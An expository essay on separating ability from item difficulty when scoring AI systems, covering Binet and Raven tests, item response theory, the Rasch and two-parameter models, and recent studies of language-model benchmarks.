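# Ability and difficulty in measuring machine intelligence, and why final scores do not reveal learning ability

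## Tests, learners and the argument about final scores

Researchers take much of their method for testing machine intelligence from the testing of people. They give an AI system a set of questions or tasks, count the successes, and compare the count with those of other systems or human test-takers. The count depends on both the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions, and psychologists have worked for more than a century on separating the two. AI scores are harder to interpret because developers can give one system many times more training than another. A high score may therefore come from a system that learns well or from one that had a great deal to learn from. How a test could distinguish these cases is a question for both machine learning and psychometrics, the science of mental measurement.

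### Equal scores from unequal training

Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Qwen 3 32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, are language models with about 32 billion parameters each (the numbers adjusted during training). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) gave both models the same tests in *Olmo 3*. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, Olmo got 80.6% right and Qwen 80.8%. On MATH, a larger collection of competition problems, the figures were 96.2% and 95.4%, and on HumanEvalPlus, a set of short programming exercises, 91.5% and 91.2%. The models scored nearly the same despite being trained on very different amounts of text. Olmo was trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the Qwen team reports about 36 trillion for its own models.

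Olmo matched Qwen on some tests with a sixth of the data, but this does not show that Olmo's makers have the better learner. On other tests the scores differ. Olmo got 57.5% and Qwen 67.3% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while Olmo led by 68.1% to 37.3% on IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. The token counts also leave out some of what Olmo learned from. In the later stages of training, Ettinger and colleagues used worked solutions generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. They then trained Olmo on about 200,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and the better answer in each pair came from Qwen 3 32B itself. Olmo therefore got some of the benefit of Qwen's 36 trillion tokens through Qwen's answers.

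Qwen's training data also complicates the comparison. It included textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code that earlier Qwen models had produced, and outsiders know little about where the rest came from. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives the company a score of 0 on disclosing how it acquires its data.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), at the same institute, made a cleaner comparison in *Olmo Hybrid*. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion parameters, and kept the size and training set-up nearly the same. Attention layers let each token draw directly on earlier ones, while the replacement layers carry a running summary of the text forward. The altered model reached the original's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with 49% fewer tokens. Someone who saw only the matching MMLU scores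 could not tell that one model had needed about half the data.

The hybrid did not "learn better" on every test. After both models had finished the main run of about 6 trillion tokens, it scored higher on MMLU Pro, a harder version of the exam (35.7% to 31.2%), but lower on programming (17.1% to 19.6%). After a further stage of training, it was no longer behind on programming.

### The terms

Discussions of cases like these easily go wrong because everyday words such as "ability" cover several different things. The *subject* of a test is the person, trained model, or model-training procedure being tested. An *item* is a part of a test that gets its own result, usually a single question, such as one AIME problem. A *score* is a subject's observed result on a set of items. Olmo's 80.6% is an average score, because Ettinger and colleagues ran each AIME problem 32 times to even out the variation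 in the model's answers.

*Skill* is how well a subject performs a given task at a given moment. A score is evidence of skill, but luck or badly chosen items can make it inaccurate. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines skill as the average result over all possible runs of the test, which any actual score only estimates.

In psychometrics, *ability* (usually written θ) is a subject's position on a scale, and *difficulty* (written b) is an item's position on the same scale. Testers infer ability from the subject's results on items whose difficulty they already know or estimate at the same time. If two students each get 80% but one sat a much harder paper, that student probably has the higher ability.

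*Experience* is the data, practice and feedback from which a subject has learned. *Priors* are whatever is built into the subject or known to it before the learning under study begins. What counts as a prior therefore depends on which learning is being studied. In a study of how Olmo learned from its 6 trillion tokens, those tokens are experience and the design of the network is a prior. Everything the finished model absorbed from the tokens becomes a prior too if the study is about how it learns the rules of an unfamiliar game.

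*Learning ability* is how well a subject turns experience into skill on tasks it could not do before. Chollet compares it by imagining two systems with similar priors and a similar amount of experience on tasks not revealed to them in advance. The system that ends up with more skill has made better use of its priors and experience. Olmo and Qwen are far from meeting these conditions. Olmo Hybrid and its predecessor come fairly close to meeting the condition on experience, and the difference in their design is what is under study.

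### Binet's comparison with peers and Raven's ruler

The idea that graded questions could reveal something about learning began with a practical problem in schools. In 1904 the French minister of public instruction appointed the psychologist Alfred Binet to a commission on Paris schoolchildren who could not keep up with their lessons. The commission decided that these children needed special classes, so it needed a way to identify them (Minton, 1998). Binet's first paper on the subject, *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905), which he wrote with the physician Théodore Simon, sets out thirty short tests in rough order of difficulty. In the first, the examiner moves a lighted match and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. In the last, the child explains the difference between abstract words such as boredom and weariness.

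The examiner then compared the child with normal children of the same age. A 1908 revision made the comparison explicit by sorting the tests into age levels. A test went into the six-year level if at least 75% of six-year-olds passed it. A six-year-old who did as well as the average eight-year-old had a "mental level" of eight.

The result helped decide whether a child went into an ordinary class or a special one, which amounts to a forecast of how the child would cope with ordinary schooling. Binet and Simon, however, wrote that they were examining only the child's present state and making no prognosis. They also wanted to keep schooling from affecting the results as far as possible, so the tests involved no reading or writing.

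They considered observing learning directly, by giving the child five minutes to memorise a passage of prose or verse, but decided that this was too long for a twenty-minute examination and that the child's attention might wander. Without such an exercise, the scale could indicate learning ability only indirectly, by comparing children of the same age. These children have had about the same time to pick up what the tests require, so a child who lags behind may have learned more slowly. That inference depends on the assumption that the children had similar opportunities to learn.

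John C. Raven, who had studied with the psychologist Charles Spearman, built a different kind of test in Britain in the 1930s. He needed it for a large study of families with intellectual disability. Examiners would visit homes, schools and noisy workplaces, and some of the people they tested could not read. In each puzzle of his Progressive Matrices, the subject sees a pattern of shapes, often a three-by-three grid, with one piece missing, and picks the missing piece from six or eight choices.

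The standard version of Raven's Progressive Matrices has sixty puzzles in five sets, and difficulty rises within each set and from one set to the next. According to Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, this arrangement makes the test work like a ruler. The puzzles are alike in kind and differ mainly in how hard they are, so a person who fails one is less likely to solve those after it. The point where someone starts to fail can then serve as a measure of their ability. Binet and Simon had claimed less for their own scale, writing that intellectual qualities cannot be measured the way a surface can, and that the scale gave a ranking that would do as well for practical purposes.

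Yang and Kunda also compare Raven's test to a ladder, in which each puzzle prepares the subject for the next. At the start, the examiner points out the correct answer to an easy example but never explains why it is correct, because the test measures whether the subject can work out what the pattern means. Yang and Kunda therefore describe the test as a measure of "learning potential". The description is suggestive, but an ordinary Raven score records how many puzzles a person solved, not how much of that success came from learning during the test.

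### Two learners: the training procedure and the trained model

When a child takes a test, the learner is clearly the child, who also sat through the lessons and goes on learning afterwards. In AI, "learner" can refer to two different things.

One is the *training procedure*, which takes in data and produces a model. It consists of the network's design, the rule for adjusting its parameters, and the recipe for presenting data to it. The other is the *trained model*, which people then use and test. Chollet's formal definitions separate the two. He calls an algorithm that creates and trains networks to play games an "intelligent system", and the finished network for one particular game a "skill program". Training involves both, but the evaluation that follows involves only the finished program, and feedback on its answers isn't used for further training. Most benchmarks work this way, so the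 scores at the start of this section are scores of finished models.

Much research on learning from less data concerns the training procedure. Merrill and colleagues changed the design of the network. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) kept the data fixed at 200 million tokens and changed the recipe: several passes over the same text, regularisation (restraints that discourage a network from memorising its data), larger models, and pooling the predictions of models trained independently. It estimates that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to predict text equally well. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) similarly compares procedures by working out how much data a reference procedure would need to match each one's error. Neither comparison measures how well the resulting models would learn anything new once in use.

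Trained models can also learn while in use, even if their parameters never change. The Memory Company's *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested two such models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, as agents that carry out requests over repeated trials. After each episode, the surrounding software turned the outcome or a user's correction into short written rules, stored them outside the model, and retrieved them when they seemed relevant. Agents with this memory did no better than agents without it on the first trial, but their success rates rose over later trials as the memory filled, while the other agents' rates stayed flat. The company also gave each model the rules collected by the other, which was possible only because the rules were stored as ordinary text outside the parameters.

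The subject in this experiment is therefore the model together with its *harness*, the software that supplies its inputs, memory and tools. The same model with a different harness is a different subject.

A model can also keep changing its own parameters after release. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method for this and explains that developers have been reluctant to allow it because a released model's benchmark reports and safety reviews all refer to one exact set of parameters. Once those parameters change, the old scores apply to an earlier version of the model.

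How well a procedure learns can differ from how well its models learn. A procedure might extract a great deal from its data but produce a model that improves little when corrected, or waste most of its data but produce a model that adapts quickly. A claim that an AI system "learns well" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether it refers to the procedure or the model.

### Yang and Kunda's argument

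Yang and Kunda's paper surveys computer programs that solve Raven's puzzles, from those of the 1960s to the neural networks of the early 2020s. Some of its remarks about AI are now out of date, including that no system had matched people at visual abstract reasoning and that most systems could attempt only the kind of task they were built for. The relevant part here is a discussion, near the end, of whether such puzzles validly measure AI at all.

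Yang and Kunda pose the problem as an analogy: intelligence tests are to people as AI tests are to AI systems. They reject the obvious way to complete it, which is to give both the same kind of puzzle and conclude that a program that solves Raven's items has the ability people use to solve them. Developers train their programs on many puzzles similar to those in the test, whereas testers keep the items secret from human subjects. Even when a program performs like a person, the cause may be different.

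Their solution relies on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory that good analogies match relations, not objects that merely look alike. They interpret Binet's tests as measuring a relation, namely how a child's ability to learn in school differed from that of the child's peers. Their history is simplified. They say the ministry hired Binet and selected pupils by the ratio of mental age to actual age, whereas Minton describes a seat on a commission and a "mental level", which American translators later changed to "mental age". However, the comparison with peers, which is the most important part for the analogy, is well documented.

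From there the argument makes three claims:

1. Ability and difficulty define each other. Items of graded difficulty serve to measure people's ability, and the responses of people of differing ability serve to establish how difficult the items are.
2. The final performance of an AI system does not sufficiently reflect its learning ability.
3. Tests of AI systems should therefore use whole learning tasks in the place that single questions have in human tests.

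The first claim is widely accepted in psychometrics. The Rasch model expresses it mathematically, with the chance of success depending only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Yang and Kunda state the second claim in a single sentence, as a contrast with human testing. The third claim is their proposal, and it depends on their definition of a *learning task* as a task together with the experience provided for learning it and the test of what was learned.

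Their example is PGM, a large collection of algorithmically generated Raven-like puzzles. Its versions differ in how far the concepts in the test puzzles are from those in the training puzzles, and the greater the distance, the harder the learning task. Each version, with its training and test puzzles, would count as one item on the scale, and a system's result on it would be its overall accuracy. A single puzzle would no longer count as an item unless its demands were so different that it amounted to a learning task of its own.

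## How ability and difficulty are defined by each other

Item response theory (IRT) gives an exact form to Yang and Kunda's first claim, that ability and difficulty define each other. It is a family of statistical models that predict each answer from the subject's ability and the item's properties. Psychologists and exam designers developed it in the twentieth century, and AI researchers now apply it to benchmarks. Its simplest member is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. In the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

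P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the subject's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and e is the constant 2.718. A subject whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit of extra ability raises the chance to 73%, two units to 88% and three to 95%, while a subject one unit below the item succeeds 27% of the time.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 75% chance of success is odds of 3 to 1. In the Rasch model, the natural logarithm of the odds equals θ − b, ability minus difficulty.

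Ability and difficulty lie on the same scale because one is subtracted from the other. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, call this their "dual character". A tester who knows either one can work out the other from the answers.

### A table worked by hand

The table shows how often three hypothetical AI systems succeed on three items when each system attempts each item many times. The numbers are chosen to fit the Rasch model exactly.

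| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| System B | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| System C | 90% | 75% | 50% |

Suppose the tester already knows the difficulties are −1.1, 0 and 1.1. System C solves item 2 in 75% of attempts, which is odds of 3 to 1, and the logarithm of 3 is 1.1. This is C's ability minus the item's difficulty of 0, so C's ability is 1.1. C solves item 1 in 90% of attempts, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the logarithm of 9 is 2.2. Adding item 1's difficulty of −1.1 gives the same ability, 1.1. By the same steps, B has an ability of 0 and A an ability of −1.1.

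Suppose B solves a fourth item, of unknown difficulty, 10% of the time, and C solves it 25% of the time. B's odds are 1 to 9, with a logarithm of −2.2, so the item lies 2.2 units above B, at 2.2 on the scale. C's odds are 1 to 3, with a logarithm of −1.1, so the item lies 1.1 units above C, also at 2.2.

A tester who knows neither the abilities nor the difficulties can still work out the distances between them from the table. C's odds are three times B's on every item, so C is 1.1 units more able than B. Item 2 is 1.1 units harder than item 1, because every system's odds on item 1 are three times its odds on item 2.

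The Rasch model can turn out to be false, even though defining ability and difficulty by each other may seem circular. It accounts for the nine percentages with only five numbers: two distances between systems, two between items, and one that positions the systems relative to the items. Most tables of nine percentages would not fit. If C had scored higher than B on items 1 and 2 but lower on item 3, no choice of abilities and difficulties could reproduce the results.

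In most tests each subject answers each item once, so there are no percentages to convert into odds. Testers instead look for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable. When they know the difficulties, the best estimate of a subject's ability is the one at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. A subject that got two of the three items right would have an estimated ability of about 0.8, because the chances of success at that ability (87%, 70% and 43%) add up to 2. When testers know neither the abilities nor the difficulties, they can estimate each in turn. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo used such a method, devised by the statistician Allan Birnbaum. It starts with rough estimates of ability, such as the number of correct answers, uses them to estimate the difficulties, re-estimates the abilities from those difficulties,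 and repeats until the estimates barely change.

Under the Rasch model, subjects who answer the same items and get the same number right receive the same ability estimate, regardless of which items they got right. Olmo and Qwen have nearly equal AIME scores, so they would receive nearly equal ability estimates, which would not show the difference in their training. IRT still lets testers place subjects who answered different items on one scale and measure the difficulty of every item.

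### Zero points and perfect scores

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty in the example moves both system A and item 1 to 3.9. The difference between them is still zero, so A still succeeds on item 1 half the time. The success rates in all the other cells also stay the same, so no data could distinguish the two versions. The zero point is therefore a convention, and an ability of 0 does not mean no ability.

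Researchers have to choose the zero point and unit of an ability scale. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, set the average ability of their 114 language models to about 0 and the standard deviation to about 1. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, did much the same for each of the 57 fields in MMLU, using a large group of models as the reference. They warn that the resulting abilities are not comparable between fields. A model with an ability of 1.2 in law and 0.8 in physics is further above the reference group's average in law, but it does not necessarily know more law than physics. To connect two scales, testers need some items or test takers common to both.

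If a subject solves all three items in the example, no finite ability fits best, because the chance of a perfect score keeps rising with ability. It is 34% at an ability of 1.1, 65% at 2.2 and 95% at 4.4. The tester learns only that the subject's ability is probably well above the difficulty of the hardest item. Statisticians can get a finite estimate by assuming in advance that abilities cluster around some average, but this assumption then largely determines the estimate.

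Scores just short of perfect also give less information than they seem to. On items that all have a difficulty of 0, a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to 0.08 units of ability, while a rise from 96% to 98% corresponds to 0.7. One or two lucky answers can therefore change the ability estimate considerably when a score is close to perfect. Psychologists call this loss of information a ceiling effect.

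Items have the same problem when every subject passes or every subject fails. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo compared about 40 AI techniques on 49 Atari video games, counting a human-level score as a success. They had to leave out seven games in which no technique succeeded, including *Ms. Pacman*, and one in which every technique did. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, 8% of their collection, because every generative model gave the same answer, usually the correct one.

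### How the mix of items shapes a score

Suppose two subjects have abilities of 1 and 2. On items with a difficulty of −3, their expected scores are 98.2% and 99.3%, about 1 point apart. On items with a difficulty of 1.5, halfway between their abilities, their expected scores are 38% and 62%, about 24 points apart. A test with 90 of the easy items and 10 of the harder ones would give them 92% and 96%, while a test with the proportions swapped would give them 44% and 66%. Before rounding, the gap is about 3.5 points on the first test and about 22 on the second, more than six times as large, although the subjects' abilities are the same.

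Under the Rasch model, however, the choice of items cannot reverse the expected order of two subjects' scores, because the more able subject has the better chance of success on every item. The less able subject can still score higher by luck, especially on a short test.

Changing the mix of easy and hard items can reverse the order of two subjects if their performance curves cross, that is, if one is better on easy items and the other on hard ones. Suppose one subject solves 90% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, while another solves 70% and 50%. If four fifths of the items are easy, the first subject scores 78% and the second 66%. If four fifths are hard, the first scores 42% and the second 54%. Both results are correct, so which subject is better depends on the test.

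### Benchmarks as distributions of difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) make this idea precise in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They place a benchmark's items on a scale from 0 (its easiest item) to 1 (its hardest) and treat the score as an average over that scale, with each region weighted by the number of items in it.

Their first result limits the error caused by *mismatch*, which occurs when a benchmark contains a different mix of difficulties from the one a user cares about. Sun and colleagues measure mismatch as the average distance the benchmark's items would have to move along the difficulty scale to produce the user's mix. They prove that the error in the score gap between two models is at most this distance multiplied by the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. For example, if the gap never changes by more than 3 points per tenth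 of the scale, a mismatch of 0.16 can distort it by at most about 5 points. Two models whose scores differ by more than that on the user's mix must rank in the same order on the benchmark.

Sun and colleagues show that an even spread of difficulties is the cautious choice when the user has no particular mix in mind. Any other spread gives less weight to some range of difficulty, and the models may differ in that range. This argument is somewhat limited because each benchmark's own easiest and hardest items set the scale, and so determine what counts as "even".

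A second result concerns *coverage gaps*, stretches of the scale with no items. Suppose training improves a model only within some range of difficulty. If that range is no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, the improvement may fall entirely inside the gap, where retesting cannot detect it. A wider range must include at least one item, so enough repeated runs will reveal the improvement.

Sun and colleagues then examined 25 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science, medicine and other areas. Ten had a mismatch of at least 0.10 compared with an even spread. The worst was ScienceQA at 0.18, and MATH-500, a sample from the MATH collection, was at 0.16. Eight had a gap covering at least a tenth of the scale. These were mostly small, but they included HumanEval, which has 164 programming exercises. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the five largest gaps together covered half the scale.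 Olmo's and Qwen's nearly identical scores on that test therefore don't show how the two models compare over large parts of the difficulty scale.

The theorems allow performance curves of any shape, but Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulties with the Rasch model, in which curves cannot cross. If the Rasch model were exactly right, a mismatch could shrink or widen the gap between two models but never reverse it. An improvement also could not go undetected because of a coverage gap, since a rise in ability would raise the chance of success on every item. Reversals and undetected improvements are possible only to the extent that real models depart from the Rasch model.

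An experiment on eight mathematics benchmarks offers modest evidence that some do. Sun and colleagues removed items from the crowded regions of each benchmark to make the spread more even, and compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 language models with the ranking on the other seven. The average rank correlation (1 means an identical order) rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while removing the same number of items at random gave 0.90. More than half of the rise came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math.

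They also tried to fill the gaps by having a language model rewrite existing problems to make them slightly easier or harder. The 12 models, whose abilities were already on the scale, then attempted the new problems. Their success rates showed how difficult each new problem was, just as systems B and C located the fourth item in the worked example. After human reviewers discarded faulty problems, the 2024 AIME set grew from 30 problems to 50, and the gaps became much smaller.

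### Discrimination

The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong subjects from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each item a *discrimination*, a:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−a(θ − b))

On an item with a discrimination of 2, a subject whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and a subject whose ability is one unit below it succeeds 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a single answer is much weaker evidence of who is abler. As long as discrimination is positive, the abler subject has a better chance on every item.

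Items also no longer count equally. A correct answer on a sharply discriminating item raises the ability estimate more than one on a weakly discriminating item, so subjects with equal scores can receive different ability estimates. In MMLU's questions on high school government and politics, Takayama and Shimizu found that language models with similar average results fell into separate bands of ability, one of which consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. Discrimination also varied greatly between fields, averaging 1.93 in government and politics but only 0.16 in high school mathematics, where the questions hardly separated the models.

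Discrimination can be negative, which means that stronger subjects fail more often than weaker ones. In *Tennis*, one of the Atari games, an agent can avoid losing points by never serving. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest that this explains the game's discrimination of −0.13, since a poor agent that does nothing avoids losing the points that a better agent loses by trying to play.

On question-and-answer benchmarks, a more common cause is a wrong answer key. For each of about 19,000 items, Land and Bikel tested whether stronger models were more or less likely than weaker ones to answer correctly. They flagged 874 items on which stronger models appeared less likely to be right. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items they did not flag. In one flagged item, the key marked as correct the statement that women are expected to take the lead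 in business meetings in Japan. The check was not fully independent, because GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong by weighing the judgements of several strong models. But Land and Bikel also inspected flagged items by hand and found recurring causes, such as errors copied from older benchmarks.

Whether the extra parameter is worth adding depends on how much data is available. Sun and colleagues compared the Rasch and two-parameter models on their 25 benchmarks, using a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, and the Rasch model did better on 21. On the other four, the two-parameter model's estimates were unreliable. Most of these comparisons used only 12 language models, which provide very little evidence about how sharply each item discriminates. The results support using the Rasch model on small samples, but they do not show that all items discriminate equally well.

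### Generality

Items now have two properties, difficulty and discrimination, while subjects have only ability. Discrimination is how steeply success on an item rises as subjects become more able. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo proposed a counterpart for subjects, *generality*, which is how steeply a subject's success falls as items become harder.

They explain the idea with a pocket calculator. An ordinary calculator fails on numbers with too many digits, but people still consider it general at multiplication because it handles everything up to that limit. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not seem general, even if it solved just as many problems, because its failures would not depend on difficulty.

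To calculate generality, they sort the items into levels of difficulty, measure the variance of a subject's results within each level, and divide 1 by the sum of these variances. A subject that solves everything up to a certain level and nothing beyond it has no variance within any level, so its generality is infinite. This is true whether that level is low or high, so generality cannot replace ability. The measure also needs graded results, such as success rates over several attempts, because if each result is either right or wrong, the average already determines the variance.

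Ability and generality were almost unrelated in the Atari results (a correlation of −0.16) and in those of a 2015 competition for game-playing programs (−0.03). Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo found this reassuring because the better programs had not become better by specialising in certain games. Treating Raven's puzzles as a ruler also depends on generality, since it works only for people who solve most of the easier puzzles and few of the harder ones.

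### One ability or several

Both the Rasch and two-parameter models describe a subject with a single ability, so a subject that is more likely than another to get one item right must be more likely to get every item right. A simple check is to count how often an AI model with a higher overall score does worse on an item than one with a lower score. Sun and colleagues found such reversals in 4% of comparisons on the 2024 AIME and 26% on MedQA, a set of medical questions. Part of the difference is noise, because they ran each AI model 32 times on every AIME problem but only four times on every MedQA question.

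*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied these departures on a larger scale, with 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy was better at ordering adjectives correctly and Smaug at deducing how three objects are arranged.

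Luo and colleagues used a latent space item response model (LSIRM), which extends the Rasch model by placing subjects and items on a two-dimensional map. For a given overall ability and item difficulty, a subject is less likely to succeed on an item that is further from it on the map. Subjects of equal overall ability can therefore do well on different items.

Items from the same task often clustered on the map by their correct answer, with "Yes" items in one place and "No" items in another. In Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, the model BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. This is what one would expect if each model always gave the same answer, even though their scores of 49% and 51% look like equal ability.

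These habits affect rankings. Luo and colleagues estimated how much of each model's fitted score came from its tendency to do better on items with particular correct answers. A model based on Phi-3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model differed by 14 correct answers overall. When the researchers removed this contribution, the Phi-3-mini model fell from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. Most models moved much less, and the median change was 61 places.

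The adjusted ranking is not necessarily closer to the truth. Luo and colleagues separately ranked 17 models by the probability they gave to the full text of each answer, which avoids any preference for labels such as A or B. The adjustment lowered the correlation between the label-based ranking and this one from 0.98 to 0.88. The map is more convincing as a description of where models differ. In a sample of 100 models, it improved predictions of held-back answers, even after Luo and colleagues accounted for the task and the correct answer.

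How badly a single ability fits also depends on the field. Takayama and Shimizu found that one common pattern accounts for 64% of the variation in MMLU results for high school psychology, but only 26% for abstract algebra and 21% for high school mathematics. A single number therefore summarises a model's results reasonably well in psychology but poorly in algebra. Estimating several abilities at once could help, but Sun and colleagues could not get stable results with two or three. Their failure was due to limited data, so it is not evidence that one ability is enough. Until researchers have larger samples, they can at least report results by task and, where models may tend to favour a particular answer, by which answer is correct.

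### Difficulty in translation

IRT also assumes that an item's difficulty stays the same across all the subjects and conditions being compared. Translated questions can test this assumption, because a translated question is supposed to be the same item. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 language models school mathematics problems in 11 languages and MMLU questions in seven, and estimated the item properties separately in each language.

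Item difficulty carried over moderately well between languages. On a scale where 1 means that every language ranks the items identically, agreement was 0.54 on the mathematics problems and between 0.51 and 0.66 in the different areas of MMLU. Discrimination hardly carried over, with an agreement of 0.19 on the mathematics problems, so a question that separates strong models from weak ones in English may fail to do so in Telugu.

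Many individual items also shifted in difficulty. Some languages are harder for the models overall, so Dhar and colleagues first aligned the difficulty scales using the items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. After this correction, 48% of the mathematics problems they tested and 32% of the MMLU questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. For MMLU in Swahili, it was 69%. Across all items, the average shift was equivalent to a change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of success. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

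Dhar and colleagues advise testers to check for shifted items and remove or retranslate them, and to choose items by difficulty alone when building a shorter test. For MMLU, they chose half the items using results in one language and checked how well the shorter test reproduced the ranking of language models in another. The rankings correlated at 0.88 when they chose items with the Rasch model, 0.78 with the two-parameter model, and 0.73 with a model that also allows for guessing. Choosing items by the share of language models that solve them, which does not require IRT, worked as well as using the Rasch model.

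### Too few independent subjects

Large exams have many thousands of human candidates, but an AI benchmark may have results from only a few dozen models. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in an item's estimated difficulty falls with the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving the error requires four times as many models. Running the same model again makes the estimate of its success rate more precise but does not add another model to the sample. Takayama and Shimizu also cite simulations by Jiang and colleagues (2026), who identify small samples of models as a challenge for IRT in AI evaluation.

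Even a long list of models may contain few independent ones, because many are slightly altered copies of others. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two had very similar patterns of right and wrong answers. Takayama and Shimizu had more than 6,500 entries for MMLU but caution that not all of them were developed independently.

Sun and colleagues defend their use of 12 models by showing that the difficulties barely change when they leave out any one. The correlation with the original estimates averaged 0.99 and never fell below 0.91, so no single unusual model determines the results. Since each new estimate still relied on 11 of the same 12 models, the test is weaker evidence of how the difficulties would change with a different dozen.

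A small sample of models provides more information if researchers record the probability each model gives to the correct answer, not only whether it answered correctly. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with these probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong results reduced errors in the estimated item properties slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong results. But many developers do not reveal these probabilities, and models that reason before answering may not have a simple one to report. The method also assumes that the probability equals the model's chance of being right. In the real MMLU data, the average probability was systematically lower than the share of correct answers, so mixing the two kinds of data can distort the comparison.

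The population of models also changes quickly. When testers add new systems to the data and re-estimate everything, an old system's estimated ability can change even though the system has not. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo recommend keeping the item values fixed between rounds of testing and re-estimating them only when the systems have changed substantially. They also mention a more radical solution, deriving difficulty from the tasks themselves so that it does not depend on which systems take the test.

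## Where difficulty values come from

If difficulty is only what the tested subjects find hard, it changes whenever the subjects change, and a new item has no difficulty until someone tries it. This objection applies to every scale built from test results, and deriving difficulty from the tasks themselves would answer it. Hernández-Orallo (2026) argues in *Artificiality's First Exam* that any benchmark calibrated on people or current AI systems becomes circular or soon saturates, meaning that the best systems solve nearly all of it. The problem is worst for testers who want to measure systems more capable than today's, because nobody can yet supply the results that would show how hard their items are.

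Part of the objection is harmless. Testers who add stronger systems may reset the zero of the scale, but this shifts every value equally. They can convert one scale into the other using just a few items common to both rounds of testing.

One set of difficulty values cannot fit both older and newer systems if items change in difficulty relative to each other. Suppose the older systems find logic puzzles 1 unit harder than trivia questions. Developers then train new systems heavily on logic puzzles, and the new systems find both equally hard. No choice of zero can reconcile the two sets of results, because the gap between logic puzzles and trivia questions is 1 unit for the old systems and 0 for the new ones.

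Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, regard this as a particular problem for AI, where the population of systems is always changing. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, note that methods based on a population usually work well for people because human populations are steadier.

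### Results from a population of AI systems

Most difficulty values for AI benchmarks still come from the results of other AI systems, through the IRT models already described. The main advantage of this method is that testers need no theory of what makes an item hard. If a question is difficult because of an odd turn of phrase that no expert would notice, the difficulty will still show up in the systems' results. The drawback is that several systems must attempt every item. Sun and colleagues, for example, had to run 12 language models on each of their rewritten problems before they could place it on the scale.

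Prediction can remove this last step. In *When AI Difficulty Is Easy*, Martínez-Plumed, Falcón and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary regression models to predict an item's IRT difficulty from the item itself, in order to tell whether a system fails an item because it is hard or for some other reason. The approach worked in areas ranging from simple classification to automated reasoning. With such a predictor, a tester can assign a difficulty to an item that no system has tried, and treat a failure on an item predicted to be easy as a sign of a cause other than difficulty.

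A predicted difficulty still depends on the population whose results trained the predictor. The predictor may also have learned features that correlate with difficulty in one set of items but not in another. Zhou and colleagues observed a similar effect when they trained predictors to use a question's wording to predict whether a particular language model would answer it correctly, rather than how difficult the question was. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A fine-tuned Llama language model scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks but 0.79 on tasks left out of its training. A simpler predictor based on an average of word meanings fell from 0.81 to 0.74.

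### Human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long human experts take to complete it, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. It pays specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

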